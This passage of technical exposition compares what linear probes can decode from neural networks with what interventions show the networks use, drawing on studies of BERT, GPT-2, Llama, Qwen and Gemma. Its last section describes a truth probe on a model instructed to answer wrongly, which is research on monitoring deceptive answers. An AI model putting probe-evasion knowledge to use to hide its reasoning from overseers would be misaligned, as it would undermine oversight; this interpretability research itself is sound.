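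A probe detected the start or end of a phrase about 25 points better than the baseline, but removing this information did not lower the network's accuracy. Removing the broad part of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in the network's accuracy after removal (p = 0.87). With only six properties, a rank correlation would have had to be close to 0.9 to reach significance, so the individual cases are better evidence than the lack of correlation.

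The result for grammatical relations provides very little evidence about whether BERT uses them. BERT's activations have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, and the random control did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct relation back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had removed more than the relation. For the other five properties, accuracy returned to near or above its original level.

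Average accuracy can also hide how much the effect of removing a property varies between types of word. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing information about broad part of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

Removing phrase boundaries from the last layer didn't reduce accuracy, but removing them from some of the middle layers did in the hidden-word version. The layer where a probe worked best also wasn't always the one that mattered most to the network. Probes found the part of speech of a hidden word most easily in the late layers, but removing it did some of the greatest damage around layer 3. Elazar and colleagues caution that their method misses information that can't be decoded linearly, and that it also removes anything correlated with the information it targets.

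### Removing, adding and swapping

Amnesic probing may remove hundreds of directions, but researchers testing a single probe's direction usually use one of three methods. In the formulas below, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v·h measures how far an activation h extends along v.

- **Remove it.** Replace h with h − (v·h)v, let the network continue, and see whether its performance on the task falls. If h is (4, 3) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then v·h is 4.8 and the new activation is (1.12, −0.84), which is perpendicular to v.
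- **Add it.** Replace h with h + cv, where c sets the size of the shift, and see whether the output changes as it would if the input had more of the property.
- **Swap its value.** Run the network on input A and record v·h_A. Then run it on input B, replace h_B with h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v, and see whether the output for B now matches A's value of the property.

Adding a direction shows that later layers can respond to it, but not that they do so in a normal run, because the shifted activation may be unlike any the network normally produces. A swap reduces this problem because the new value along v comes from a real input. Removal most directly tests whether the network needs the information, but if removal does no damage, the result is hard to interpret because the network may have another copy elsewhere.

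All three tests need a comparison with other directions, and preferably with another task. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the direction between the average text and image representations in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both. Accuracy on navigation problems described in words fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Removing a direction along which activations are large might do more damage just because it takes away more, so they also tried random directions matched for the amount removed. These also didn't reproduce the difference between the tasks.

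### A swap that wakes an unused pathway

Even a successful swap can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

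The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. Swapping the value from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, adds (2, 2, 0) to h = (1, 0, 1). This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5, although the swap did not change the unit that carries the input. The swap took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and used it to activate the dormant unit.

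Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model usually continues with "Mary". According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name to later heads, and the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by trial and error so that swapping activations along it produces the desired output. They looked for a direction that would make "John" more likely than "Mary", both inside that MLP and in the residual stream just after it.

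The scores below show what share of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, on average. A score above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the receiving weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
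| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the MLP, most of the effect depended on a component that the MLP's output weights map to zero, and swapping the entire activation didn't help. The three-unit network showed the same pattern. It can easily occur in the MLP because the output weights map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 activation dimensions to zero. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks.

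Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They think such directions reflect how networks spread information over many units, and argue that the check would also reject good directions. In their example, the third unit of the small network does carry the input. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), but part of that direction has no effect on the output. When they swap along only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5.

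However, the swap formula requires a direction of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is exactly 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way, so the check can't tell the two apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units exchanges the roles of the two directions.

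Wu and colleagues point out that swaps inside the GPT-2 MLP changed the model's final answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so removing almost half of the preference through one of them is a large effect. On either interpretation, the swap isn't good evidence that this MLP normally carries the position signal. A swap along a direction is more convincing if swapping the whole activation has a similar effect.

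### Why ordinary regression favours quiet directions

Researchers usually train a probe, then test whether the network uses its direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that the fitting method can affect whether the probe passes this test. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number such as a year. Ordinary regression minimises the squared error, and ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

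The effect of the penalty is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations. The coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so the best weight for each component doesn't depend on the others. Let z be an activation's coordinate along one component and f the number to predict, both with their averages subtracted. With n examples, the weight w for that component minimises

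Σ (wz − f)² + λw²

The derivative with respect to w is 2Σz(wz − f) + 2λw. Setting it to zero gives w(Σz² + λ) = Σzf, and dividing by n gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of z with f, and σ² is the variance of z.

Without a penalty, a component's weight is cov/σ², which can be very large when the activations barely vary along that component. Suppose a high-variance component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the label, while a low-variance component has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the low-variance component, even though the high-variance one contributes five times as much to the probe's predictions. With a penalty of λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001, and the probe points along the high-variance component.

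A low-variance component can get a large weight without any real connection to the label. In a sample of n examples, chance gives it a covariance with the label of about σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the label. The unpenalised weight is then about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a penalty, the weight instead approaches zero as σ shrinks.

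As λ becomes very large, σ² hardly matters and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a label that is 1 for a share π of the examples and 0 for the rest, the covariance of the activations with the label is

πμ⁺ − π[πμ⁺ + (1 − π)μ⁻] = π(1 − π)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

This points along μ⁺ − μ⁻, so the probe's direction approaches the mass-mean direction as the penalty grows. The formula offers another reason why, in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the mass-mean direction often changed a model's answers more than the direction from a fitted classifier did. It doesn't imply that the largest penalty is best.

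### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested these predictions on people's birth years. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and trained probes on the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. Earlier researchers had found a direction there that affects the year the model outputs, so a failed intervention would suggest a problem with the probe.

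To test a direction, they swapped its value between two people. If the model uses that direction, its answer for someone born in the 1920s should move to the 1980s after a swap with someone born in the 1980s. For each pair, they calculated the average decade the model predicted, with decades numbered from 0 to 9, and took its squared difference from the second person's decade. The intervention loss is the average of these squared differences over many pairs. They also used DAS to train a direction on the results of swaps, with no prediction task.

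| Direction | Error in predicting the year | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The plain probe predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe and DAS roughly halved the loss, but a loss of 7.1 still corresponds to a typical error of about 2.7 decades, so they only partly controlled the answer.

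The ridge probe's direction was 26.3° from the DAS direction, although each candidate ridge probe was trained only to predict the year. Two unrelated directions would have been almost perpendicular. The ridge direction also had little overlap with the top principal component, whose variance of 25,570 was thousands of times larger, so the probe hadn't simply found the direction of greatest variance.

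An intermediate penalty worked best. As the penalty λ increased, the probe's direction moved closer to the DAS direction and its intervention loss fell, but beyond a certain point both trends reversed. Emneby and colleagues chose λ by intervention loss. Researchers usually choose it by predictive accuracy, and the results don't show that doing so would find an equally good direction.

Components that have no effect individually might still have one in combination. To check this, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search for an effective direction among the 100 components with the largest weights in the plain probe. They found none, but those components held only about 35% of the probe's squared weight.

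Swaps along other directions changed Llama's answers, so its output does depend on birth year. The plain probe failed because it found the wrong direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and that accuracy alone can't identify which of them, if any, the model uses.

### When held-out accuracy doesn't help

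Held-out data did reveal a problem with the plain probe on Llama. When Emneby and colleagues trained the probes on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the plain probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. In their other experiment, held-out testing did not reveal the problem.

That experiment used a small transformer that predicts the next symbol from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction depends on the probability of each state given the symbols so far. The researchers call these probabilities the belief. They could calculate the correct belief for every sequence, and the output the transformer should give if an intervention changed that belief.

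A plain probe and a ridge probe were trained to predict the belief, using every sequence of up to eight symbols. The plain probe's error was about 40 times smaller than the ridge probe's, and on held-out sequences it was still about ten times more accurate. But its intervention loss was about 110 times larger. Choosing between the probes by held-out accuracy would therefore have selected the plain one, even though steering with it had almost no effect.

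A single component with a variance of around 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the plain probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be mostly rounding error, so this is an extreme example of the problem. The test doesn't show how often held-out accuracy fails in large models.

Emneby and colleagues point out that they tested only one language model and that their theory covers regression, while most probes are classifiers fitted by logistic regression. They prove only that unpenalised regression is prone to this fault. Their evidence that ridge regression finds directions the network uses comes from experiments on these two models.

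### Counting objects in images

Accuracy and effect can also differ by position in the network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and has an activation for each. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and its final activation determines the answer. They fine-tuned the model to count between 1 and 10 simple shapes, and it did so with 100% accuracy.

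Researchers trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token and then swapped whole activations between images. One image might contain a square and a rectangle, and the other only the square.

| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does a swap change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch containing an object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Patch containing an object | Final | Over 90% accuracy | No |
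| CLS | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

In the middle layers, replacing the square's activation with its counterpart from the two-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images contained the same square. A probe trained on such patches would have shown little of this effect. But the patches didn't carry a precise count. Copying the rectangle's activation from a three-object image into an image containing only the rectangle raised the answer to 2, but never to 3.

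The model's answer comes only from the CLS token, so the patches can't affect it once attention has stopped moving information from them to that token. This explains the idle information in the final layers. The CLS result in the middle layers is harder to interpret, because later layers may still be writing the count into that token and would then overwrite the swapped value. The failed swap therefore doesn't prove that the earlier information was useless.

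### Category directions that barely steer

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of directions for categories, such as a city's country or an animal's biological group, with their effect on the model's output. They derived each direction from the model's own computation. Accuracy was the share of items for which the correct category's direction scored highest. To measure the effect, they subtracted the direction for the original category (France, for Paris) and added the direction for another (Germany). The edit succeeded if the model then gave the new category a higher probability than the original.

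| Model | Organisms, accuracy | Organisms, successful edits | Research topics, accuracy | Research topics, successful edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For organisms, Qwen3 14B had higher accuracy than Llama 3.1 8B but less than a quarter as many successful edits. Sakata and colleagues kept only items for which the models had already chosen the right category, so Qwen must use some information about the category, but these directions give little control over its answer. Random edits of the same size almost never worked, with a success rate of 0.0014 on Llama 3.1 8B compared with 0.56 for the real directions.

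Directions learned from one subject area often remained accurate in another, but edits along them succeeded much less often. Accuracy that transfers usually counts in a probe's favour, but it did not guarantee that the directions would affect the output.

A fitted classifier steered better than averages here, as it did for sycophancy in Bajwa and Poesio's study. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded 35% of the time with a linear classifier and 16% of the time with the average activation for each category. The classifier's training data included part of the test set, which gave it some advantage.

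### Inside a truth probe

A probe's direction can affect the output even if its highest-weighted features have very little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, and the direction still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

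In one study, researchers split the activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. The list had 16,384 directions. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in it. The top 100 in each ranking shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

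They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer switched between "True" and "False".

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- |
| 16 features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features ranked highly on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and by how active they are | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

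Alignment with the probe is a poor guide on its own because a closely aligned feature may rarely be active. Taking activity into account nearly tripled the effect, so the probe did contain useful information about which features mattered. Removing the shared features didn't make the model more honest. Almost all the changes were from "True" to "False", which fits the idea that these features contribute evidence for "True".

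The study covers one model, one layer and one task, and the autoencoder reproduces the activations only approximately. Removing the probe's whole direction at that layer left about 82% of the answers unchanged, so for most statements the model could reach the same answer without the information the probe reads there.
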